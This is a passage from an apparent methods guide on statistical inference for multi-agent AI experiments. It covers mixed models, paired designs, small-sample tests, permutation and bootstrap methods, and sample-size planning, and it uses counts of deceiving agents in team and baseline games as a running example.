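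These figures come from single agents answering questions. The few data on interacting agents suggest that chance within a scenario can matter more. In the opinion experiments by Fadel and colleagues, described in the previous section, groups with the same model and topic but different seeds had an ICC of only 0.18 for the final variance of opinions. Single agents' results can vary just as much by chance on long tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, with 432 configurations per task and five runs of each. In 42% of the combinations of task and configuration, some runs finished the task and others did not. They conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs each. That is reasonable for these four tasks, but more runs on them would not show how the configurations compare on other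 tasks.

### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the average effect and the variation between scenarios together. For a yes-or-no outcome in a game of scenario $s$, with $T=1$ for the team arm and $T=0$ for the baseline, it could be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_s + (\beta_1 + v_s)\,T$$

Here $p$ is the probability of harm, and the left side is the log-odds of harm, which can take any value while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. The fixed effects $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe a typical scenario. The random effects $u_s$ and $v_s$ are scenario $s$'s deviations from it in the general level of harm and in the response to the team arrangement. The model usually assumes that these deviations are normally distributed, and it estimates their variances.

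Because the outcome is not a continuous measurement, this is a *generalized* linear mixed model. The NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), proposes such models for AI benchmarks and fits them to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical models estimate each system's underlying ability, the difficulty of each question, and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. They also separate the variance between questions from the inconsistency of repeated answers to one question. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, both averaged roughly 83% accuracy, but the table questions varied more in difficulty, and repeated answers to the same table question were more consistent.

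For accuracy on the wider population, the mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals. NIST attributes the narrower intervals to additional assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data. A multi-agent study with three scenarios gains much less from a mixed model, because three values provide very little information about the variance of $u_s$ or $v_s$. The result will therefore depend heavily on the assumptions or on the software's defaults.

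Analysts also have to choose which random effects to include. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares language models with and without web search, gives each prompt its own random intercept, the counterpart of $u_s$. This accounts for some prompts being harder than others in every condition, but not for search helping on some prompts and hurting on others, which would require a term like $v_s$. In a multi-agent study, leaving out $v_s$ has the same effect as ignoring $\sigma_\delta^2$ in the formula for the difference between arms, and makes the interval too narrow for any claim about scenarios beyond those tested.

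### Crossed opponents, seeds and judges

Opponents add another source of variation. Suppose a model under test plays $S$ scenarios against each of $O$ opponent models, with $R$ games per combination. If scenarios and opponents are both samples from a wider class, the variance of its mean score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_O^2}{O}+\frac{\sigma_{SO}^2}{SO}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{SOR}$$

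where $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_O^2$ are the variances due to scenarios and opponents, and $\sigma_{SO}^2$ is the variance due to particular combinations of the two. With two opponents, $\sigma_O^2/2$ remains however many scenarios the researchers write.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found this kind of limit in 22 agent benchmarks, with harnesses in place of opponents. Tasks are nested in benchmarks, while models and harnesses are partly crossed. They measured reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of score variance that reflects lasting differences between the systems being ranked. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of a model and a harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, because changing the harness can change which model looks best. Among the benchmarks whose design they report, most had two harnesses and the rest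 had three. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

Adding benchmarks helped more. By their projection, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for rankings meant to hold across diverse tasks. Testing a model against a fixed set of opponents is the multi-agent equivalent of a fixed combination. The model's score may be very precise, but it applies only to those opponents.

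Standard errors can account for crossed clustering by scenario and opponent without a mixed model. The analyst adds the variance clustered by scenario to the variance clustered by opponent, then subtracts the variance clustered by scenario-opponent combination, because the sum counts twice every pair of games that share both. The method needs many scenarios and many opponents, which multi-agent studies seldom have.

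Fadel and colleagues crossed three seeds with three models and four topics to get 36 sets of matched runs. Each seed fixed the agents' starting opinions and the random networks for all three models, and was used in 12 of the 36 sets. Groups lost more of their variance in opinion than the same agents did alone, by an average of 0.212 (interval 0.166 to 0.260). The interval comes from resampling the 36 sets as if they were independent. Fadel and colleagues warn that it is probably somewhat too narrow, and that their tests show consistency across these conditions, not generalization beyond them.

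No resampling scheme could fully solve the problem with only three seeds, but comparing the seeds directly shows roughly how large it is. The extra loss had the same sign for all three seeds in 28 of 36 combinations of model, topic and network, so the main finding is unlikely to depend on one lucky population of agents. The results for individual countermeasures are less secure, because a countermeasure's effect typically varied between seeds by more than its average size.

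A judge that scores every game is an extreme case of sharing, because running more games does not average out its errors. If the judge errs equally in both arms, the error cancels out of the comparison, but its errors often depend on the text it is scoring. In the opinion experiments, one model rated every agent's stance from the agent's texts, and it agreed with a human annotator less on texts by Qwen than on texts by the other two models tested. By its ratings, opinions ended up significantly less varied in fully connected groups than in groups with a sparser network (p = 0.022 after correction for three comparisons), but the p-value was 0.11 when the agents' own declared stances were used instead. The extra loss in groups was equally common by either measure.

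### Pairing games on purpose

Sharing can also make a comparison more precise. If researchers play each seed once in each arm, an unusually difficult setup affects both games of the pair, and much of its influence drops out of the difference. With $n$ pairs, standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_B$ in the two arms, and a correlation of $r$ between paired games,

$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_T\sigma_B}{n}$$

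Suppose the ten team games and ten baseline games of the running example used the same ten seeds, in the order listed. The differences in the number of deceivers are then 3, 0, 3, 3, −1, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 2. Their average is still 2 of 8 agents, or 25 percentage points, but the standard error falls from 12.1 points to 8.1 because the paired games have a correlation of 0.61. Analysts can only use pairs that the design created, because any correlation produced by matching unrelated games afterwards would come from luck or from the analyst's choice of pairs.

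A shared seed does not guarantee a useful correlation, because two games can diverge once a move differs. Zhang and colleagues make this point about a smaller study of 72 matches, in which they fixed the seed, the seat and the opponents while changing the model or harness. A second study of this kind had 48 matches, with six pairs for each comparison of harnesses. For Qwen3.8-Max in Splendor, the standard error implied by the published placements is 8.3 points with pairing and 13.4 without. In 7 Wonders, the paired results were uncorrelated, and the standard error is about 20 points with or without pairing. Six pairs are too few to measure such correlations well, but the difference between the two games is a reason not to count on a large gain from pairing when planning a study.

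The analysis also has to account for the pairing. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, 2021) examines field experiments in economics that match villages or schools into pairs and treat one of each pair. Researchers usually analyze individual villagers or students, give each pair its own intercept in the regression, and cluster the standard errors by village or school. When both members of each pair have the same number of observations, this gives exactly half the variance estimate that clustering by pair would give. With an intercept for each pair, the two members carry the same information about how far the pair's effect lies from the average, but the usual method counts it as two independent pieces. If there are many pairs and the treatment has no effect, a test at the 0.05 level then gives a false positive 16.5% of the time.

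In 372 regressions of this kind from published experiments, 162 effects were significant with the original standard errors and 109 were significant with clustering by pair. The halving follows from algebra, so it also occurs in a multi-agent study that analyzes agent records with an intercept for each seed and clusters by game. In the running example, that analysis would give a standard error of about 5.5 points instead of 8.1.

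Ignoring the pairs is usually the safer mistake because it tends to overstate the standard error, as in the unpaired figure of 12.1 points. Small groups cause a milder false-positive problem. In simulations by de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar with an intercept for each group, clustering by unit gave 8.0% false positives with five units per group and 6.6% with ten. For paired games, the simplest safe method is to reduce each game to one number, subtract within each pair, and calculate the standard error from the differences.

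## Standard errors and tests when there are few games

Most of the intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. That multiplier comes from the central limit theorem, which holds that the mean of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed, even if the observations are not. With 3 to 30 games per arm, the approximation can be poor. The mean of a few lopsided scores is not normally distributed, and researchers also estimate the standard error from the same few games, so it is often too small by chance.

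Student's t-distribution deals with the uncertain standard error by using a larger multiplier. The size of the multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which for the mean of $n$ games is $n-1$. If game scores are normally distributed, the figures are:

| Games | Correct multiplier | How often ±1.96 standard errors contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% |
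| 30 | 2.05 | 94% |

In the running example, which has ten games per arm, the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.04, but a t-test gives 0.056, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

A larger multiplier doesn't help when every game ends the same way, because the estimated standard error is zero. If none of five games ends in collusion, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, from 0% to 43%, better reflects which collusion rates five games can rule out.

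Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each interval contained the true rate, which is called its coverage. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval's coverage was only 92.5%. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short. The Wilson interval did well at all four sizes, as did a simple Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, under which every rate is equally likely before seeing the data. For $s$ harmful games out of $n$, the Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. For zero harmful games out of five, the interval is 0.4%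 to 46%.

The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian interval, because they drew the true rates from the same distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally at least as good as the normal interval's. Still, rates of serious harm are often close to zero, and the Wilson interval needs no assumption about which rates are likely.

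They also simulated questions in correlated groups. With little data, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct coverage, while the ordinary and clustered standard errors did not. So clustering at the right level, as Miller recommends, is necessary but does not guarantee a correct interval when there are few clusters.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed small-sample advice for AI evaluations and introduces a Python package called evalstats. The package's choice of methods is based on simulations of yes-or-no, continuous and rating-scale scores, mostly with 15 to 100 items. It uses the Wilson interval for a single rate and a t-interval on the log-odds scale for an average of scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of agents that deceive. For paired data, it tests yes-or-no outcomes with a version of McNemar's test,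 which uses only the pairs whose two results differ, and numerical outcomes with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size.

The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude every experiment with ten games per arm. Arawjo says that the project needed a cutoff and that the simulations only loosely informed this one, so it doesn't prove that 14 items are useless. The package's intervals for unpaired comparisons are also not yet validated, and a comparison of separately started team and baseline games is unpaired unless the researchers matched them by design. For the smallest multi-agent experiments, the better evidence comes from medicine and economics, where researchers have long had to compare a handful of hospitals, villages or states.

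### Game averages and the Welch test

This section uses a smaller invented study than the running example, with five games per arm and eight agents per game. The numbers of deceiving agents are 2, 3, 1, 8 and 2 in the team games, and 1, 0, 2, 1 and 1 in the baseline games. The average share of agents that deceive is 40% for the teams and 12.5% for the baseline, a difference of 27.5 percentage points. Each method below starts from this difference.

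| Method | 95% interval for the difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 80 agents treated as independent | 9 to 46 | 0.005 |
| Clustered standard error, no correction | −1 to 56 | 0.055 |
| Clustered, CV1 correction | −7 to 62 | 0.10 |
| Clustered, CV3 correction | −11 to 66 | 0.14 |
| Welch t-test on game averages | −15 to 70 | 0.15 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | – | 0.09 |
| Permutation test | – | 0.10 |
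| Resampling whole games | 5 to 60 | 0.01 |

The Welch test is the simplest of the defensible methods. The analyst reduces each game to one number and combines the standard errors of the two arms, as in the running example. The variances here are 7.7 and 0.5 in units of agents squared, so

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{7.7}{5}+\frac{0.5}{5} = 1.64$$

The standard error is therefore 1.28 agents, or 16 percentage points, and the difference of 2.2 agents is 1.72 standard errors from zero. The degrees of freedom come from Welch's formula, where $v_T$ and $v_B$ are the two terms of the sum and $k_T$ and $k_B$ are the numbers of games:

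$$\text{df} = \frac{(v_T+v_B)^2}{\dfrac{v_T^2}{k_T-1}+\dfrac{v_B^2}{k_B-1}}$$

This gives 4.5, although there are ten games. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the team arm, so the test is about as uncertain as one based on five games.

Simulations of medical trials that assign whole clinics or hospitals to a treatment support this approach. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations with six clusters and no real effect. Analyzing one average per cluster kept false positives at about the intended 5%, while uncorrected mixed models gave about 8.5%. Uncorrected generalized estimating equations, another common way to analyze individual records while allowing for clusters, gave 18.5%. Small-sample corrections corrected the excess false positives in both methods.

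The choice of method also matters in real data. Kahan and colleagues reanalyzed a trial of blood transfusion with 936 patients in six clusters, three per arm. Every method gave the same estimate, that the restrictive policy saved 0.7 units of blood per patient. The p-value was below 0.001 without accounting for the clusters and 0.01 with either uncorrected method. The corrected methods gave 0.04 and 0.15, and the analysis of cluster averages gave 0.12. The ICC was only 0.01, but with about 156 patients per cluster, that was enough to affect the p-value.

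A t-test on a few averages assumes that they are roughly normal, and the team game with eight deceivers clearly strains this assumption. The test generally tolerates such departures fairly well. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022) simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters, some of them with skewed differences between clusters. An unweighted t-test on cluster summaries produced too many false positives in only 1% of the scenarios.

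Thompson and colleagues summarized each cluster by its log-odds, which are undefined when nobody in the cluster has the outcome, so they added half an event and half a non-event to every cluster. With about ten people per cluster and an outcome rate of 10%, this biased the estimated effect substantially toward zero. They consider such small clusters with rare outcomes unlikely in practice, but a game with eight agents who seldom deceive is one, so the bias matters more for multi-agent work than for medicine. Summarizing each game by the share of agents who deceive avoids the problem. A mixed model is an alternative, but with eight clusters of about ten people, the best version they tested gave false positives only 0.8% of the time on average, which is safe but reduces power.

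An outlier can also raise a t-test's p-value even when it widens the difference between the arms. If the team game with eight deceivers had only four, the difference would shrink from 27.5 to 17.5 points, but the Welch p-value would fall from 0.15 to 0.054. This happens because the extreme game raises the standard error proportionally more than it raises the difference. When a p-value depends on one game, it is worth reading that game's transcript and plotting all the game averages.

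### Corrections to clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error is more flexible than a test on game averages because it works in a regression that also adjusts for the scenario or includes details of individual agents. But the standard formula gives too small an estimate when there are few games. It measures each game's distance from its arm's average, which is calculated from the same games, so the distances are too short. In a balanced design with five games per arm, the estimated variance is on average four fifths of what it should be.

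*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) compares three corrections. CV1, the most widely used, multiplies the variance by roughly $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the total number of clusters. In the example this is about 10/9, but correcting the shortfall requires 5/4. CV2 adjusts each cluster for its influence on the fitted averages. In a balanced design like this one, it multiplies the variance by the full 5/4 and gives exactly the Welch standard error. CV3 corresponds to leaving out one cluster at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes, and here it multiplies the variance by about 1.41. The p-value then usually comes from a t-distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. The example has nine, twice as many as in the Welch test, so CV3 gives a slightly smaller p-value than the Welch test despite its larger standard error.

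No number of clusters guarantees that these methods are reliable. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, CV1 can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavorable ones. They generally find CV3 more reliable. The methods are least reliable when one cluster is much larger than the rest or when only a few clusters received the treatment. With a single treated cluster, the CV1 standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five. A researcher who compares one expensive simulation of a thousand agents with 30 cheap baseline runs has this problem, and more baseline runs will not solve it.

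### The wild cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap test generates many artificial data sets in which the null hypothesis is true and checks how often they look as extreme as the real one. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the restricted wild cluster bootstrap for nearly all regressions with clustered data, at least as a check. In the example it works as follows:

1. Assume that the arms do not differ, and calculate the overall average, 2.1 deceivers per game. Record how far each game lies from it.
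2. For every game, toss a coin to decide whether to keep this deviation or reverse its sign. All the agents in a game keep or reverse their deviations together, which preserves the correlation within games.
3. Add the deviations back to 2.1 and calculate the t-statistic for the difference between the arms.
4. Repeat, and count how often the artificial t-statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one.

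Ten games have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sign patterns, so a computer can check them all. The t-statistic is at least as extreme as the observed value in 94 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.09.

Reversing signs assumes that deviations in either direction are equally plausible. This can be far from true. For example, reversing the deviation of the game with eight deceivers produces a game with −3.8 deceivers. Three games per arm also allow only 64 sign patterns, which come in mirror-image pairs. MacKinnon and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies each deviation by one of six values instead of two, which yields many more patterns but adds no information about the games.

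When only a few clusters are treated, clustered standard errors find effects too often, while this method usually finds almost none, even when they exist. There is also little theory to support using it with very few clusters. *Randomization Inference* (2024) identifies only one analysis that covers this case, and that analysis requires the explanatory variables to be distributed similarly across clusters. This condition seems hard to meet when each game belongs entirely to one arm, because the arm is an explanatory variable that never changes within a game.

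### The permutation test

A permutation test doesn't need a standard error formula or assume a normal distribution. If the team arrangement has no effect on any game, each of the ten games would have had the same result with the other label. The analyst therefore keeps the ten results fixed, reassigns the labels in every possible way, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction.

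There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten games to label as team games. The real team games contain 16 of the 21 deceivers. Thirteen assignments put at least 16 deceivers in the team arm and another 13 put at least 16 in the baseline arm, so the p-value is $26/252$, or 0.10. If the game with eight deceivers had only four, the p-value would be the same, because the same 26 assignments would be at least as extreme as the real one.

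The number of assignments limits how small the p-value can get. The strongest possible result is complete separation, where every team game has more deceivers than every baseline game. Only the real assignment and its mirror image are then that extreme. With $k$ games per arm, the smallest two-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2k}{k}} = \frac{2\,(k!)^2}{(2k)!}$$

| Games per arm | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
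|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

With three games per arm, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if all 24 team agents deceive and none of the baseline agents do. In their experiment with cloned agents, Zheng and colleagues ran each of the five additional models three times per arm, so the test could not have reached significance for any one of those models in a single scenario. Multiplying p-values by the number of tests to correct for multiple comparisons makes significance even harder to reach.

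Other methods can produce smaller p-values from three clusters per arm, but only by adding assumptions. In the blood transfusion trial, for example, one corrected analysis gave a p-value of 0.04, which is lower than any two-sided permutation test on six clusters can give. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, reports that a permutation-style test performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. If such a test relies on relabeling the six clusters, its p-value cannot fall below 0.10, or below 0.05 if it tests for an effect in one direction that the researchers chose beforehand.

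Adding baseline games is an easy way to lower the smallest possible p-value. Three team games and ten baseline games allow 286 assignments, so this minimum lies between 0.0035 and 0.007. Its exact value depends on the data because, with unequal arms, swapping the team and baseline labels no longer gives another valid assignment. The estimate of the team average would still rest on only three games.

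Pairing raises the smallest p-value that a permutation test can produce. If researchers play each seed once in each arm, the test can only swap the two labels within a pair, so $k$ pairs allow just $2^k$ reassignments. With five pairs, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below $2/32$, or about 0.06, whereas with five unpaired games per arm it can fall to 0.0079. With six pairs, it can fall to 0.03. A study with five pairs may therefore gain precision from pairing but cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with a two-sided permutation test.

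When each game has a yes-or-no outcome, the permutation test is the same as Fisher's exact test. Harm in four of five team games and in none of five baseline games gives a p-value of 0.048. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test guarantees its error rate at any sample size but is often too conservative with few observations.

The guarantee depends on the games being exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of labels is equally plausible under the null hypothesis. Separately started runs of the same setup normally satisfy this, but they may not if the researchers ran all the team games first and the developer updated the model before the baseline games. Running the games from both arms in random order is therefore safest. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) recommends permutation where exchangeability is plausible and reversing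 the signs of whole clusters where it is not.

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is also stricter than equal averages, because it requires that the team structure have no effect on any game. A team structure could make deception vary more from game to game without changing its average rate, and the test might then reject because of the difference in spread. This matters mostly when the arms have different numbers of games.

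### Resampling whole games

Resampling whole games is easy to program and correctly treats the game as the unit. The analyst draws five team games and five baseline games at random with replacement, then recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form the 95% interval, which in the example runs from 5 to 60 points. The p-value is twice the share of resamples in which the teams do not deceive more than the baseline, here 0.01. By this method the result looks almost as strong as when the 80 agents are treated as independent.

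Five games are too few to represent the full range of games that might have occurred. Every resample is drawn from the same five results, so its average varies less than the average of five new games would. The standard deviation of the resampled differences is 14.3 points, compared with the Welch standard error of 16, and the percentiles are not adjusted for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few games. The game with eight deceivers makes the problem worse because it is missing from a third of the resamples.

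Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how the method deteriorates on real benchmark results. Problems in GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark, are variants of a smaller number of templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, calculated a 95% interval by resampling whole templates, and checked whether it contained the score on the full pool. Coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. The same exercise used 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, resampled by the software repository they came from:

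| Repositories | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 91% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 1 | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. The same would happen in a study with one game per arm.

Arawjo reaches a similar conclusion for independent items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached the intended coverage on continuous and rating-scale scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew. MacKinnon and colleagues are also wary of resampling clusters, which in simulations can give far too many or far too few false positives.

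If the evaluated data contain too few clusters to show how much clusters differ, that information has to come from elsewhere. Qiu estimated the ICC from separate pilot data and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage for the average success rate to between 93% and 98%, even in the designs where resampling failed. It worked much less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%. A multi-agent study could similarly use an ICC from earlier games of the same kind, but the accuracy of its intervals would depend on how closely those games match the new ones.

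### What a nonsignificant result means

Neither the Welch test nor the permutation test is significant in the five-game example, but this does not show that the team arrangement does not increase deception. The Welch interval runs from −15 to 70 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a modest reduction in deception, no effect, or an increase more than twice as large as the one observed. With this much variation between games, the difference would have had to exceed about 42 points to be significant.

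With three games per arm, a nonsignificant permutation test gives no information about the effect, because the researchers could have predicted the lack of significance before running any games. They can still report the six results and an interval, and use them to plan a larger study.

A claim that two arms are equally safe needs positive evidence. Researchers have to state in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Five games per arm will rarely be enough for this unless the results hardly vary between games, and even then the lack of variation may be due to chance. For example, if no harm occurs in five baseline games, the Wilson interval still includes harm rates of up to 43%.

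Researchers should also choose the method before seeing the data. In this example, the p-values from the Welch test, the corrected clustered standard errors, the wild cluster bootstrap and the permutation test range from 0.09 to 0.15, and in another data set they could easily fall on both sides of 0.05. A researcher who runs all four methods and reports the smallest p-value has more than one chance of a false positive, even with a single outcome and a single model.

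## How many games an experiment needs

Before running any games, researchers can calculate how many they need. They choose a significance level (usually 5%), a power (usually 80%) and the smallest effect they want to detect, and they estimate how much results vary from game to game. *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) derives the required sample size for economics experiments that compare two averages.

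Suppose each arm has $n$ games, results have standard deviation $\sigma$ in both arms, and the true difference is $\delta$. The standard error of the difference is then $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A result is significant when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around $\delta$, and 80% of them are larger than $\delta$ minus 0.84 standard errors. Power is therefore 80% when $\delta$ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

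$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{(\delta/\sigma)^2}$$

Detecting an effect of one game-level standard deviation takes 16 games per arm, and detecting an effect half that size takes 63. In general, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of games needed.

When the budget fixes the number of games, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the design detects with the stated power. With ten games per arm, it is $\sqrt{15.7/10}$, or 1.25 standard deviations. In the running example, the standard deviation of the game results is 27 percentage points (from the average of the two arms' variances), so the minimum detectable effect is 34 points, larger than the observed difference of 25. Detecting a true difference of 25 points with 80% power would take 19 games per arm.

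These figures assume a normal distribution. A t-test needs a larger effect when games are few:

| Games per arm | Minimum detectable effect, formula (standard deviations) | Same, t-test | Same, t-test, running example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 83 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 55 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 36 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 25 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 11 |

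Most economics experiments put at least 30 people in each condition. List and colleagues note that this habit has little basis unless the researcher is looking for an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. The roughly 30 games per cell in *Aligning AI Teams* are ample to detect a gap as large as the 59 points on the sepsis task, but probably too few to detect one as small as the 3 points on the news task. Correcting for many tests raises the required number further, and the calculation is in a later section.

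The standard deviation is usually the least certain input. If the running example were a pilot study, its 20 games would be compatible with a true standard deviation between about 20 and 40 points. Detecting a 25-point difference would then take between 11 and 40 games per arm.

The number of games needed also depends on the outcome measured. Suppose each game gives only a yes-or-no result, with harm in 50% of team games and 25% of baseline games. The corresponding formula for proportions then gives 58 games per arm, three times as many as for the share of agents that deceive. Fisher's exact test needs somewhat more. Researchers who can measure the extent of harm in a game should therefore not reduce it to whether any harm occurred, unless that is what they want to know.

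Splitting games unequally between arms can make better use of a budget. List and colleagues show that each arm should get games in proportion to its standard deviation, but the gain is small. Even when one standard deviation is twice the other, equal arms need only 11% more games in total for the same precision. Differences in cost can matter more. The best ratio of games is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost ratio. If a team game costs nine times as much as a single-agent game and results vary equally in both arms, playing three single-agent games for every team game makes the variance of the estimated difference 20% lower than equal arms would for the same money. The team arm still needs enough games for a reliable standard error.

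### Planning for several scenarios

Miller gives a version of the formula for benchmarks on which two models, A and B, answer the same $n$ questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 at the usual levels. The difference between the models' long-run scores has variance $\omega^2$ across questions. Scores for repeated answers to one question have variance $\sigma_A^2$ for model A and $\sigma_B^2$ for model B, and the models answer each question $K_A$ and $K_B$ times. In a multi-agent experiment, scenarios replace questions, arms replace models, and $K$ is the number of games per scenario in each arm.

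In Miller's first example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and repeated answers do not vary. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points then takes 969 questions. In the second example, the benchmark has 198 questions and repeated answers have variance 1/6. Asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5, and unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.6.

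With the same variances, an experiment with 12 scenarios and five games per arm in each could detect a difference of about 34 points. Unlimited games of those 12 scenarios would reduce the detectable difference to 27 points, and detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 88 scenarios. Miller's variances are invented, so these figures are only rough, but a study with a handful of scenarios can clearly support a claim about a whole class only if the effect is very large or very consistent.

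The required sample looks much smaller when researchers treat the tasks as fixed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) counts whole runs of a benchmark. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. These small numbers are enough because each run averages over many tasks.

### More agents or more games

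Doubling the number of games reduces the variance of an arm's average more than doubling the number of agents in each game. Twice as many games halves the variance. With an ICC of 0.3, going from 8 to 16 agents per game reduces it by only 11%, since the factor $[1+(m-1)\rho]/m$ falls from 0.388 to 0.344. Even going from 8 to an unlimited number of agents per game would reduce it by only 23%.

To account for clusters, List and colleagues multiply the earlier formula by the design effect. They consider an experiment with 1,000 participants per arm, an ICC of 0.1 and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment has 75% power with 50 clusters of 20 people in each arm, and 45% with 20 clusters of 50.

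They also derive the cluster size that gives the most precision for a fixed budget. If starting a cluster costs $c_k$ and each member costs $c_m$, the best size is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\,\sqrt{\frac{c_k}{c_m}}$$

At an ICC of 0.3, eight agents per game would be the best choice only if starting a game cost about 27 times as much as running one agent in it. Reaching a new village in a field experiment can easily cost that much, but starting another game between language models costs very little beyond the agents' own computation. Large games can even cost more per agent, because when all agents read all messages, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the total text they read.

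Adding agents also changes the game. Two mafia members among 16 players face a different problem from two among eight, and an agent in a larger team may be less likely to do a check that another agent could do. Researchers should therefore choose the number of agents to suit the situation they want to study. They can then spend the rest of the budget on games, and pair the games if the design allows it. The pairing described earlier lowers the minimum detectable effect in the running example from 34 points to 23.

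### Exaggerated effects in small experiments

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations and each arm has ten games, which gives power of about 20%. The standard error of the difference is 0.45 standard deviations, so an estimate has to exceed 0.88 to be significant. Any significant estimate is therefore at least 1.75 times the true effect, and the average is 2.25 times the true effect.

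The running example is such a case. With a standard error of 12.1 points, a difference had to reach 23.7 points to be significant in the first, normal-based test, and the observed difference was 25. If the true difference were 13.5 points, or half a standard deviation, any significant result would have overestimated its size by at least 10.2 points.

Statisticians call this a type M (magnitude) error, measured by dividing the average absolute size of the significant estimates by the true effect. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives a ratio of about 3.5 for a test with 10% power. Part of the excess comes from taking absolute values, which makes estimates in the wrong direction positive, so the ratio is 1.4 even when nonsignificant estimates are included. Overestimates are smaller with adequate power. Simulations in *Accuracy when inferential statistics are used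 as measurement tools* found that they averaged 12% to 15% at 80% power and about 5% to 6% at 90%.

An effect observed in a small pilot is a poor basis for planning, especially if the researchers went ahead because the pilot looked promising. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* recommends calculating power, exaggeration and the risk of a wrong sign from a theoretically plausible effect. Researchers can do this before a study to choose its size, or afterwards to judge how far to trust the result.

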